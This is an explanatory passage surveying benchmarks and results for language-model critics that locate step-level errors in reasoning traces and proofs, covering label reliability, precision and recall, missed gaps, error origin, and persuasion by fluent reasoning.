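Hard2Verify and OPV-Bench contain no raw traces. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a proof. They prompted the models to divide their proofs into steps. After discarding unsuitable responses, such as those with a few long, dense steps, they had 200 solutions.

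Experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, so the average solution has about nine steps, about four of them wrong. The accuracy rates in the paper imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were flawless. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the solutions, and only 4 of those were flawless.

The annotators applied error propagation, so four wrong steps don't necessarily mean four separate mistakes. A critic can therefore do well at labelling every step by finding the first error and flagging most of the steps after it.

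The annotators also penalised gaps. If a proof left out a case, they marked the step that drew the conclusion as wrong. That standard suits a competition proof, but it would be harsh on a raw trace, where a model may try an idea before justifying it.

Hard2Verify's strength is that its errors are natural and come from some of the best models of 2025. These errors also survived whatever checking the models did before writing the proof, so they may be subtler than the slips a model catches in its own trace. But the benchmark doesn't test how well a critic handles abandoned approaches or mistakes that the model later repairs.

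OPV-Bench is closer to raw traces. Wu and colleagues collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models on problems from school to undergraduate level, excluding multiple-choice and true-or-false questions because a model can get them right by guessing. The models' final solutions left out crucial steps, so the team had DeepSeek-V3 condense each trace into about seven steps. The benchmark has about 2,200 of these summaries, and roughly half contain errors. Experts marked only the first error in each flawed summary.

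The summaries can hide errors as well as introduce gaps. The prompt described the text to DeepSeek-V3 as a "standard solution" and asked for a version without logical gaps, although it also prohibited new content. While trying to avoid gaps, the model may silently repair a flaw, so a label that is correct for the summary would be wrong for the trace.

The annotated solutions also lean towards cases that were difficult for the team's own checking model. In each round, the model checked every solution several times, and 80% of the solutions chosen for annotation were those on which its verdicts were least consistent.

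### Inserted errors

LensBench, from June 2026, uses long traces, but its errors are artificial. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (*ReasoningLens*, 2026) started from a public collection of traces and had GPT-5.4 remove any that already contained errors. GPT-5.4 then chose places for new errors and rewrote the passages there. Human reviewers discarded a trace if a rewritten passage didn't fit its surroundings, if the wording revealed the insertion, or if the type of error was ambiguous. This left 130 traces.

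In one of these, the question is how likely three random points on a circle are to form an acute triangle. The right answer is 1/4. In section 24, GPT-5.4 changed the value of $\int_0^{1/2} x\,dx$ from 1/8 to 1/4, so the trace arrives at a probability of 1/2. In section 28, GPT-5.4 changed a known formula so that the chance of all three points lying on one semicircle became 3/8 instead of 3/4, which gives a probability of 5/8 for an acute triangle. The trace still concludes that the answer is 1/4.

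Later steps don't use either error, and both errors produce results that contradict the final answer. A critic could find them by noticing the contradictions, without checking the integral or knowing the formula. A natural error is often harder to notice because the model treated it as correct and wrote later reasoning that agrees with it.

LensBench also defines error broadly. Its five categories are knowledge, logic, form, "overthinking" (needless repetition) and "safety" (harmful content and leaks of sensitive information). The paper's recall figures are consistent with 438 labelled items, of which 213 are overthinking and 33 are safety problems. The other 192 (44%) are mistakes in the usual sense. An overall LensBench score therefore largely measures how well a critic spots repetition.

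| Benchmark | What the critic reads | Size | Errors | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBench | Raw traces, 16 sections on average | 1,236 | Natural, mostly from traces with wrong answers | Every section |
| Hard2Verify | Written solutions, about 9 steps | 200 | Natural | Every step |
| OPV-Bench | Summaries of traces, about 7 steps | About 2,200 | Natural, but possibly altered by the summary | First error |
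| LensBench | Long traces with rewritten passages | 130 | Inserted by GPT-5.4 | Location and type of each inserted error |

### How reliable are the labels?

None of these benchmarks comes with a good measure of how often independent experts agree. He et al. gave some traces to more than one group of annotators to calculate a consistency rate, but they don't report the rate.

Pandit and colleagues don't report one either, though their process was more thorough. One expert graded each solution, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review took another hour or so. The 52 annotators had the official solutions and could also use language models, which might bias some labels towards the judgements models tend to make.

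For OPV-Bench, three experts judged each solution independently. Wu and colleagues kept a solution only if all three found it correct, or if at least two placed an error within two steps of each other. Among the flawed solutions they kept, all three experts agreed on 77% for school problems, 85% for competition problems and 100% for undergraduate problems. These figures are high partly because the team had already removed the solutions with the worst disagreements, and it doesn't report how many it removed.

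The number discarded may well have been large, since ProcessBench discarded about 30% of its solutions over disagreements, even though they were short and came from weaker models. Discarding disputed cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes errors that even experts find hard to judge. Critics would probably score lower if these errors were included.

A team that inserts errors into a trace knows where they are, but it can't be sure that the rest of the trace is sound. Zhang and colleagues relied on GPT-5.4 to screen out traces that already contained errors, and their review rules cover only the inserted errors. If a critic finds a real mistake that GPT-5.4 missed, the benchmark counts the finding as a false alarm.

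### Newer traces and closed models

DeltaBench's traces come from models released between November 2024 and January 2025. Traces have become much longer since then. The average trace that Wang and colleagues collected in 2026 is nearly as long as the longest one in DeltaBench. Newer models may also make different kinds of errors, as the contrast between QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 suggests.

Replacements have been slow to arrive. In August 2026 Wang and colleagues still found very few datasets for this task and tested their critics on DeltaBench and Hard2Verify. LensBench is newer, but Zhang and colleagues don't name the models that wrote its traces.

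For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label individual steps in reasoning from ten models. The tasks require a model to reason from a supplied text, for example by answering questions about a document. Annotators judged whether each step was faithful to the text, and the benchmark separates faulty deductions from claims that the text doesn't support. Faithfulness is a narrower question than correctness, since a true step may have no basis in the text. *GRACE* calls its material "chain-of-thought" traces, a term that covers both raw traces and the short step-by-step answers that any model can give on request.

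A cheaper option is to have language models annotate the traces. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) does this to study step-level errors in traces from DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and other models. The team repeated the annotation of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1 and reached the same main conclusion. This approach can keep up with new models, but it works better for studying traces than for ranking critics, because when a critic disagrees with a model's label, the critic may be right.

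Raw traces from closed models are also hard to get. Since o1, OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its reasoning models' traces, and other developers have since adopted similar limits. Of the three models that produced DeltaBench's traces, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was closed. Hard2Verify covers stronger closed models, but it includes only their written solutions. Outside researchers therefore have to test critics mostly on traces from open models, and they can't easily check whether the results hold for traces from the most capable systems.

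## How many of the errors do critics find?

In early 2025 the best critic found just over half of the wrong sections in raw traces, and most of its flags were false alarms. The table shows some of the original DeltaBench results, for which He and colleagues asked each critic to find every wrong section in a trace. Figures are percentages averaged over traces.

| Critic | Type | Recall | Precision | Macro-F1 |
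|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | General model | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General model | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning-trained | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning-trained | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning-trained | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B | PRM | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

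GPT-4-turbo missed 43% of the wrong sections, but about 63% of its flags were wrong, so false alarms hurt its performance more than misses did. Most of the other critics had high rates of both misses and false alarms. GPT-4-turbo found no errors in 31% of the traces, and DeepSeek-R1 found none in 59%.

From GPT-4-turbo down to o1-preview in the ranking, precision varied only between 31% and 37%, while recall ranged from 28% to 57%. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how readily each critic flags a section, which may be why GPT-4o-mini beat the more capable GPT-4o.

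### Reasoning-trained critics

Reasoning-trained critics had no advantage in these results. DeepSeek-R1 was as precise as GPT-4o but found fewer errors, and o1-preview scored about the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model without long reasoning. In the failures He et al. examined, o1-preview often assumed that a trace was correct without checking it properly. Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often answered the question themselves instead of critiquing the trace. So the low scores partly reflect how these models handled the instructions, and partly their ability to recognise errors.

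Eight months later, the results for written solutions were very different. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics and PRMs on Hard2Verify, and the reasoning-trained models did clearly better than the others. When labelling every step, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 85.8, o3 had 75.3 and DeepSeek-R1 had 62.3. Among the models without long reasoning, Kimi K2 scored 42.8, GPT-4.1 24.7 and Llama-3.3-70B 18.4.

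The weaker critics failed because they approved almost every step. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it passed 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues also noticed that models better at solving hard mathematics problems tended to rank higher as critics. They suggest that a critic may need a certain level of problem-solving ability to check such solutions. If so, reasoning-trained models would have a larger advantage on olympiad proofs than on DeltaBench's mixture of subjects.

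### PRMs and their cutoffs

A PRM's result on DeltaBench depends heavily on the cutoff below which a score is flagged as an error. He et al. set it at one standard deviation below the average score. If most scores are low and a few are high, this cutoff can fall below nearly all of them, so few errors are flagged. That may be why Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B had a recall of 2.5%.

HitRate@k measures a PRM without a cutoff. It ranks the sections of a trace from the lowest score to the highest, takes the lowest $k$ as the set $S_k$, and compares them with the set $E$ of wrong sections:

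$$\text{HitRate@}k = \frac{|S_k \cap E|}{\min(k, |E|)}$$

If a trace has three wrong sections and two of them are among the five lowest-scored sections, HitRate@5 is 2/3. In a trace of 16 sections with at most five wrong ones, picking five sections at random would give a HitRate@5 of 31% on average.

| PRM | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 41% | 63% | 76% |
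| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% | 53% | 69% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data | 9% | 43% | 65% |

The Skywork PRM looks far better here than on macro-F1, where it scored 2.2. It ranked many of the wrong sections near the bottom by score, but the cutoff flagged hardly any of them.

He and colleagues also tried a second cutoff, which raised the best PRM's score from 29.2 to 46.5, above GPT-4-turbo's. They consider this an overestimate because the cutoff forces a PRM to flag a fixed share of sections. They describe the cutoff as the lowest 5% of all scores, but that can't be right, because flagging 5% of sections would mean less than one flag per trace, too few to reach the reported recall of 74% with a precision of 40%. So it's hard to say whether PRMs were worse than critics on these traces.

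PRMs also did poorly on Hard2Verify. The best of them at labelling steps, UniversalPRM-7B, had a balanced F1 of 60.3, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had 35.5.

### The critics of 2026

Wang and colleagues gave the same critics the same prompt on both benchmarks, so their results are the best available comparison between raw traces and written solutions. In the table, the scores for gpt-oss-120b are averages of three runs. Specificity and the share of sections or steps flagged are calculated from the published rates.

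| Critic | Material | Flagged | Recall | Precision | Specificity | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Hard2Verify | 44% | 82.8 | 78.8 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | DeltaBench | 42% | 62.5 | 17.1 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hard2Verify | 32% | 62.5 | 81.7 | 89.9 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | DeltaBench | 33% | 50.7 | 17.3 | 68.9 | 58.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | 26% | 53.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
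| gpt-oss-120b | DeltaBench | 24% | 42.2 | 19.9 | 78.1 | 54.7 |

Most critics miss many of the wrong steps in written solutions but raise few false alarms. Opus 4.6 found 62.5% of the wrong steps, and more than 80% of its flags were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 56.5% with similar precision. Kimi K2.6 found 37.4%, and 87% of its flags were right. GPT-5.4 is the exception, with recall as high as its precision. Running a critic several times can reduce misses. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight runs of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, but with more false alarms.

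On raw traces, false alarms are the bigger problem. A typical DeltaBench trace has 16 sections, of which annotators marked about 1.8 as wrong. At GPT-5.4's rates, a critic finds 1.1 of those and also flags 5.5 sections that the annotators did not mark. Someone using it to check a trace would have to read about six flagged sections to find one that the annotators had marked.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show the current limit.

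### How a critic that flags everything would score

The low precision is partly due to how few sections count as wrong. The earlier formula for precision can be rearranged to give the share of wrong sections, $p$, from a critic's published rates:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\text{precision} \cdot (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{recall} \cdot (1-\text{precision})}$$

The results for GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b all imply that about 11.4% of sections contain errors. A critic that flagged every section would therefore have a precision of 11.4% and an F1 of 20.4 with all sections pooled. GPT-5.4 scored 26.9 on the same measure and Opus 4.6 scored 25.8. Flags from these two models are right about one and a half times as often as flags placed at random.

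The 11.4% figure is surprisingly low. Wang and colleagues followed DeltaBench's scoring code, which counts a section as wrong if annotators marked it as containing an error or as not useful. He and colleagues reported that 27% of the reasoning was redundant, so the share of wrong sections should be at least that high. This may be because the labels stop before the end of many traces, in which case Wang and colleagues' pooled scores treat the unlabelled remainder as correct.

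DeltaBench's rule of ignoring flags beyond the last annotated section would make sense if so, and it matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that the rule removes 64% of GPT-5.4's false alarms and 69% of Opus 4.6's. It would also remove many false alarms from a critic that flags everything. If $f$ is the share of its false alarms that remain, its pooled F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + f(1-p)}$$

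For the two real critics, $f$ is between 0.31 and 0.36, which gives a critic that flags everything a score between 42 and 45. Under the same rule GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 and Opus 4.6 scored 44.9, so they may have done hardly any better. This estimate assumes that the real critics' false alarms are spread evenly over the correct sections. If the real critics' false alarms come mostly towards the end, the rule removes a smaller share of the false alarms from the critic that flags everything, and that critic's score is lower.

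The three critics scored between 55 and 62 on balanced F1, which gives no credit for flagging everything, while a coin toss would score 50. Measured by these labels, the critics have only a little ability to tell wrong sections from right ones.

### Have critics improved on raw traces?

The best critic's macro-F1 on DeltaBench has risen only a little since early 2025, from 40.8 for GPT-4-turbo to 47.2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 65.6% and a precision of 42.9%, both somewhat higher than GPT-4-turbo's. Opus 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 43.4, and its recall of 54.1% was slightly below GPT-4-turbo's.

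GPT-4-turbo is an unusual baseline, though, because it beat nearly every other critic of its time by a wide margin. Reasoning-trained critics have improved much more. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them in He and colleagues' original results, scored 28.4, almost 19 points below GPT-5.4. Even gpt-oss-120b, which is cheap to run, scored between 38 and 40.

Neither comparison is fair, because the two teams used different prompts, and the prompt can greatly affect the score. *When the Chain Breaks* tested GPT-5 with two prompts on 13 DeltaBench traces that annotators had relabelled sentence by sentence. GPT-5's F1 was 4.4 with the paper's sentence-level adaptation of DeltaBench's prompt and 47.0 with another benchmark's prompt, which required a yes-or-no decision about each sentence. DeltaBench's prompt was designed for sections, so the adaptation may have made it less effective. Still, some of the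 critics of 2025 might have done much better with a different prompt.

Wang and colleagues' prompt may also understate what newer critics can do. It tells the critic to list specific defects, with quotations as evidence, and to leave out any it rates below 4 out of 5 for specificity. Pandit and colleagues' prompt asks only for a verdict on every step. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with this simpler prompt and between 65 and 69 with the more elaborate one. The difference was small for GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the simpler prompt and 83.9 with the other. A prompt that produces more flags might not help on DeltaBench, where false alarms are already the main problem.

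DeltaBench's labels may also limit how high a critic can score. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 61.8, and a panel of three gpt-oss-120b critics that discussed their findings reached 61.5. The same panel scored 82.3 on Hard2Verify. If critics flag real errors that the annotators didn't mark, a better critic won't necessarily score higher. According to *When the Chain Breaks*, DeltaBench's labels leave out errors that the model may have corrected later in the trace.

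Results on another test, LensBench, suggest that more capable critics find more errors in long traces. With Qwen3-32B, Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis system had an F1 of only 34.6 for logic errors and 39.0 for knowledge errors. It did notably better on both with stronger models. The errors were inserted, though, and may be easier to spot than natural ones. So although DeltaBench's top score has barely improved, that is weak evidence about critics' ability.

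### Are raw traces harder than written solutions?

All three critics in the comparison above did worse on raw traces. Balanced F1 was 22 points lower for GPT-5.4, 15 for Opus 4.6 and 14 for gpt-oss-120b. The gap isn't explained by the prompt, which was the same, or by how common errors are, which doesn't directly affect balanced F1.

The subjects don't seem to explain it either. Hard2Verify contains only mathematics, the subject in which most critics scored lowest in the original DeltaBench results. GPT-4-turbo, for example, had a macro-F1 of 37.6 in mathematics, compared with 43.1 in programming, 45.5 in science and 42.2 in general reasoning. Hard2Verify's olympiad-level problems are also harder than most of those in DeltaBench. Both the subject and the difficulty should lead to lower scores on Hard2Verify.

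The labels are a more serious concern. From Hard2Verify to DeltaBench, specificity fell further than recall for all three critics. GPT-5.4 lost 24 points of specificity and 20 of recall, and Opus 4.6 lost 21 points of specificity and 12 of recall. Each critic flagged almost the same share of the text on both benchmarks, but its flags usually disagreed with the annotators on DeltaBench, whereas they had usually agreed on Hard2Verify.

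Some of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of an error. Wang and colleagues told their critics to flag any step that builds on an earlier mistake. Hard2Verify's annotators followed the same rule, but DeltaBench's definition of a wrong section doesn't clearly include such steps. If a model makes a mistake in section 4 and relies on it until the end, a critic that follows the instructions flags section 4 and everything that depends on it, which could count as one success and many false alarms. Flagging a mistake that the model later corrects can also count as a false alarm.

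The difference in rules also raises recall on Hard2Verify, where a critic that finds one mistake can then flag the steps that build on it. Some of the apparent misses on DeltaBench may be sections that were useless but contained no mistake, since Wang and colleagues' prompt covered bad reasoning but not wasted effort.

The relabelled traces from *When the Chain Breaks* avoid some of these problems, because the annotators also marked errors that the model had corrected. With its better prompt, GPT-5 found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. On Hard2Verify, its published scores imply a recall of about 79%, assuming that it missed errors more often than it raised false alarms, as most critics there did. This suggests that raw traces are harder even with more complete labels, but the comparison rests on 13 traces, and the two tests differ in their prompts and in the size of the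 units judged. Raw traces are probably harder to check than written solutions, but the gap of 14 to 22 points probably exaggerates the difference.

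## Which errors do critics miss, and why?

On raw traces, critics find calculation errors most easily and usually struggle most with strategy errors, where a model uses an unsuitable method. He and colleagues compared critics and PRMs on the five most common error types in DeltaBench. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors but 23 on strategy errors. A small PRM, Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data, scored 22 on calculation errors and much lower on the other four types.

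One plausible reason is that a critic can check a calculation in isolation, but to recognise a bad strategy it has to work out where the strategy leads, and perhaps know a better one. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Annotators may also find strategy errors harder to label, because trying a method that fails is a normal part of a trace. The F1 scores are also hard to interpret, because a false alarm has no true error type, so it is unclear which type's score it lowers.

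Calculation errors made up a much smaller share of DeepSeek-R1's errors than of QwQ-32B-Preview's. If this pattern holds as newer models improve, their remaining errors may mostly be the ones that critics are worst at finding.

Researchers have proposed several other reasons why critics miss errors. They have used raw traces to study how persuasive reasoning sways critics and how poorly models critique their own work. Most of the evidence on missing steps, errors that surface late and critics' overall bias comes from shorter text.

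### Missing steps

A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) started with short explanations in which GPT-4V judged whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. They checked that the explanations were sound, then altered some by deleting a step the conclusion needed, making one step contradict another, or adding an invented detail. Then 800 people each read one explanation and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models did the same task.

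| Alteration | People who reported an error | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 16% of the unaltered explanations, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses.

The models missed some errors consistently, not just by chance. When Park and colleagues repeated the model test five times on 50 explanations of each kind, the models caught the contradictions every time but never caught 58% of the missing steps.

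The prompt strongly affected how many missing steps a model detected. With a general question about factual or logical errors, it detected 31%. With a prompt that defined all three kinds of error, it detected 79%, and the false-alarm rate on unaltered explanations stayed at 20%. So many of the misses may have happened because the general question didn't make clear that a gap counted as an error. A third prompt, which told the model to look specifically for missing premises, raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50% and made the model worse at finding contradictions and invented details.

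*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found even lower detection rates in short solutions to grade-school math problems. Four small models approved between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a required step deleted. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. Approving a solution with a deleted step isn't always a mistake, because the models had to decide whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a missing line of arithmetic.

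Two studies outside reasoning suggest that the problem is more general. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that researchers had altered. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries added, but the two smaller models noticed only 10% to 15% of the entries removed. The largest noticed 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each complete list. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at identifying text missing from a document and did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. This fits the paper's hypothesis that attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other, has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

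None of these four studies used raw traces. A gap may be harder to judge in a raw trace, because a model often skips a step and returns to it much later.

### Where an error enters and where it shows

A critic can also notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong step. On DeltaBench, GPT-4-turbo found at least one real error in 69% of the traces but the first error in only 57%. The figures for GPT-4o were 51% and 37%, so in about a quarter of the traces where it found a real error, it missed the first one. Some of the later errors probably resulted from the first and others were unrelated, but the figures don't separate the two.

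Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, studied early mistakes that show only through their consequences. One of their examples is an explanation of what causes a boy's diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 contain reasonable statements about the immune system, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Furosemide is a drug, and beta cells produce insulin. A method that checks each step against the earlier ones marked step 5 as the error and missed the mistake in step 2.

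Their own method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), uses a language model to test each step in two directions. In the incoming test, the model checks whether the step follows from the problem and the steps before it. In the outgoing test, it checks whether the step is a sound basis for the next one. Let $I_i$ and $O_i$ be 1 if step $i$ passes the incoming and outgoing tests, and 0 if it fails. The mismatch set contains the steps that pass the first test but fail the second:

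$$M = \{\, i < n : I_i = 1,\ O_i = 0 \,\}$$

Here is an invented example. The question is how many days there are from 1 February 2100 to 1 April 2100.

> 1. I need the days in February plus the days in March.
> 2. 2100 is divisible by 4, so it's a leap year and February has 29 days.
> 3. February has 28 days and March has 31, so that's 28 + 31 = 59.
> 4. The answer is 59 days.

Step 2 is wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the critic doesn't apply this rule and accepts step 2, then step 3 contradicts a step it has accepted. A critic that only checks forwards therefore rejects step 3, which is correct. After accepting the faulty step, such a critic can only flag a later step or none at all. The outgoing test gives a warning at step 2, which belongs to the mismatch set because it doesn't support step 3.

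Wang, Yang and colleagues express this as a comparison between two positions. The first is where forward checking rejects a step, and the second is where either test gives a warning:

$$\tau_{\text{forward}} = \min\{\, i : I_i = 0 \,\} \qquad \tau_{\text{both}} = \min\big(\{\, i : I_i = 0 \,\} \cup M\big)$$

The second position can never be later than the first, because adding members to a set can't raise its minimum. In the example, $\tau_{\text{forward}}$ is 3 and $\tau_{\text{both}}$ is 2. The paper also proves that the incoming tests alone can't always locate the earliest warning, since two traces can have the same incoming results but different outgoing ones. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. Neither guarantees that the step with the earliest warning is the one that introduced the error.

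PRO therefore treats the warning as a clue. It splits the two steps around a mismatch into smaller pieces and checks them again. If the conflict remains, the model lists up to five suspect steps from the whole trace, rewrites each one and applies both tests to the result. In the example, correcting step 2 would give February 28 days, which agrees with step 3. Rewriting step 3 to use 29 days would make it agree with step 2, but its total of 60 would conflict with step 4. Step 2 is therefore the more likely error as long as the model applies the rule about century years in the rewrite. Finally, the model ranks the suspect steps using the repair results, their order and the position of the warning.

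The repair test seems less suited to inherited errors. If step 3 had also used 29 days, correcting step 2 would make the two steps conflict, and the test would count against step 2, even though the error started there. The final ranking could still select step 2, but only by overriding the test result.

The table compares PRO with Graph of Verification, a forward-only method. "Errors located" is the share of flawed traces in which the method named the exact first error, and "correct accepted" is the share of flawless traces that it approved. Each cell gives the forward-only result, then PRO's, in percent.

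| Model doing the checks | ProcessBench: errors located | ProcessBench: correct accepted | Medical: errors located | Medical: correct accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 → 68.1 | 94.8 → 94.3 | 27.6 → 40.0 | 81.8 → 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 → 76.8 | 97.4 → 90.7 | 28.9 → 38.2 | 80.4 → 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 → 80.7 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 33.8 → 42.2 | 59.1 → 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 → 70.5 | 93.3 → 92.8 | 12.4 → 27.1 | 88.4 → 86.7 |

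On the 400 grade-school problems from ProcessBench, PRO barely improved on forward checking. It located more errors in the medical traces, but with three of the four models it also rejected 8 to 11 percentage points more of the flawless ones, so part of the gain may come from being stricter in general. Llama-3.3-70B is the best evidence for the method, because with PRO it located more than twice as many errors and rejected hardly any more of the flawless traces.

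PRO depends heavily on its final ranking. With Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench, the full method located 68% of the errors. Removing only the ranking lowered this to 45%, which was worse than the 56% located with the outgoing test, the splitting and the ranking all removed. Without the ranking, the outgoing test can evidently mislead a critic about the source of an error.

The ProcessBench solutions are short, and the 225 flawed medical traces contain inserted errors, so neither set consists of long raw traces. PRO's advantage grows with reasoning depth in an artificial arithmetic task, but Wang, Yang and colleagues leave longer traces to future work.

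### The pull of fluent reasoning

Seeing a trace can also lead a critic to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using raw traces from three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1. Ten models judged whether an answer was correct, once seeing only the answer and once seeing the trace as well. The questions came from two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

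Qwen3-8B got only 23% of its answers right on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how the judges assessed these answers before and after they saw the model's reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
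| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

When the two small judges saw the working, they accepted nearly every answer. With the working, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. A right answer can come with flawed or hesitant working, so a judge that penalises every flaw will reject right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the working, every judge became more likely to accept the answer. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks convincing even when it is wrong.

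They then tested whether the judges responded to the text's flow or its accuracy. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days, and in another version they made the statements false. The answers stayed the same, so a judge that looked only at the answer would not have changed its verdict.

With the original working, Qwen3-8B as judge accepted 91% of the answers. This fell to 61% when true statements were inserted at the beginning and to 48% when false ones were inserted there. For GPT-4o the figures were 49%, 18% and 23%. Interrupting the working lowered acceptance more than making the inserted statements false did, and GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers with the false statements than with the true ones. True statements had less effect at the end, where Qwen3-8B accepted 86% of the answers and GPT-4o accepted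 39%.

This is direct evidence about raw traces, but the judges had to assess the answer, not locate errors in the working, and give a verdict without reasoning first. A critic that checks each step might be harder to persuade.

Style affects people as well. Park and colleagues reworded their explanations to sound more or less certain. Participants reported errors in 47% of the neutrally worded explanations and 41% of the confidently worded ones. These figures seem to include the unaltered explanations, so the confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports.

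### Models reading their own traces

In DeltaBench, reasoning-trained models were worse at finding errors in their own traces than in other models' traces. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, with an F1 36% lower on its own traces. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview also did worse on their own.

In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on logic puzzles. They gave QwQ-32B flawed reasoning and asked whether it was sound. The model recognised the flaws in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's attempts but only 17% of its own. In another 11% and 15% of cases, respectively, it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before giving a verdict. When the researchers asked it to reconsider some of the flawed reasoning it had approved, it reversed its verdict only 4% of the time.

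Both comparisons could have a simpler explanation than models favouring their own work. The flawed traces mostly come from problems that the model that wrote them got wrong, so a model checking its own flawed traces is working on problems it has already failed, while another model's failures include problems the critic could have solved. The two sets of traces may also differ in difficulty, since DeepSeek-R1's traces contain so few calculation errors that they may be harder for any critic.

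Results on written solutions support this second possibility. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's proofs. Gemini and GPT-5 both found errors least often in Gemini's proofs. All three models, including Claude itself, found errors most easily in proofs by Claude, the weakest of the three. The difficulty of the proofs seems to have mattered more than who wrote them.

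*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* also provides evidence that models don't simply favour their own answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them straight after writing them. When separate judges saw the same answers and working, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.7% and the larger Qwen3-14B accepted 62.6%.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tries to isolate the effect statistically, using questions about medical images. It controls for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how easy each model's mistakes are to accept. Even so, for each of the six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced the answer itself. This is better evidence that models have trouble with their own mistakes, but the cause could still be ignorance, since a model that doesn't know a fact is likely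 to give the wrong answer and then fail to notice.

Using a different critic doesn't fully solve the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### A leaning towards acceptance

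Some critics miss errors because they accept solutions too readily. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a critic under-critical if it approves a flawed solution and over-critical if it rejects a flawless one. On Hard2Verify's written solutions, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode approved 94% of the flawless solutions but located the first error in only 13% of the flawed ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 88% and 4%.

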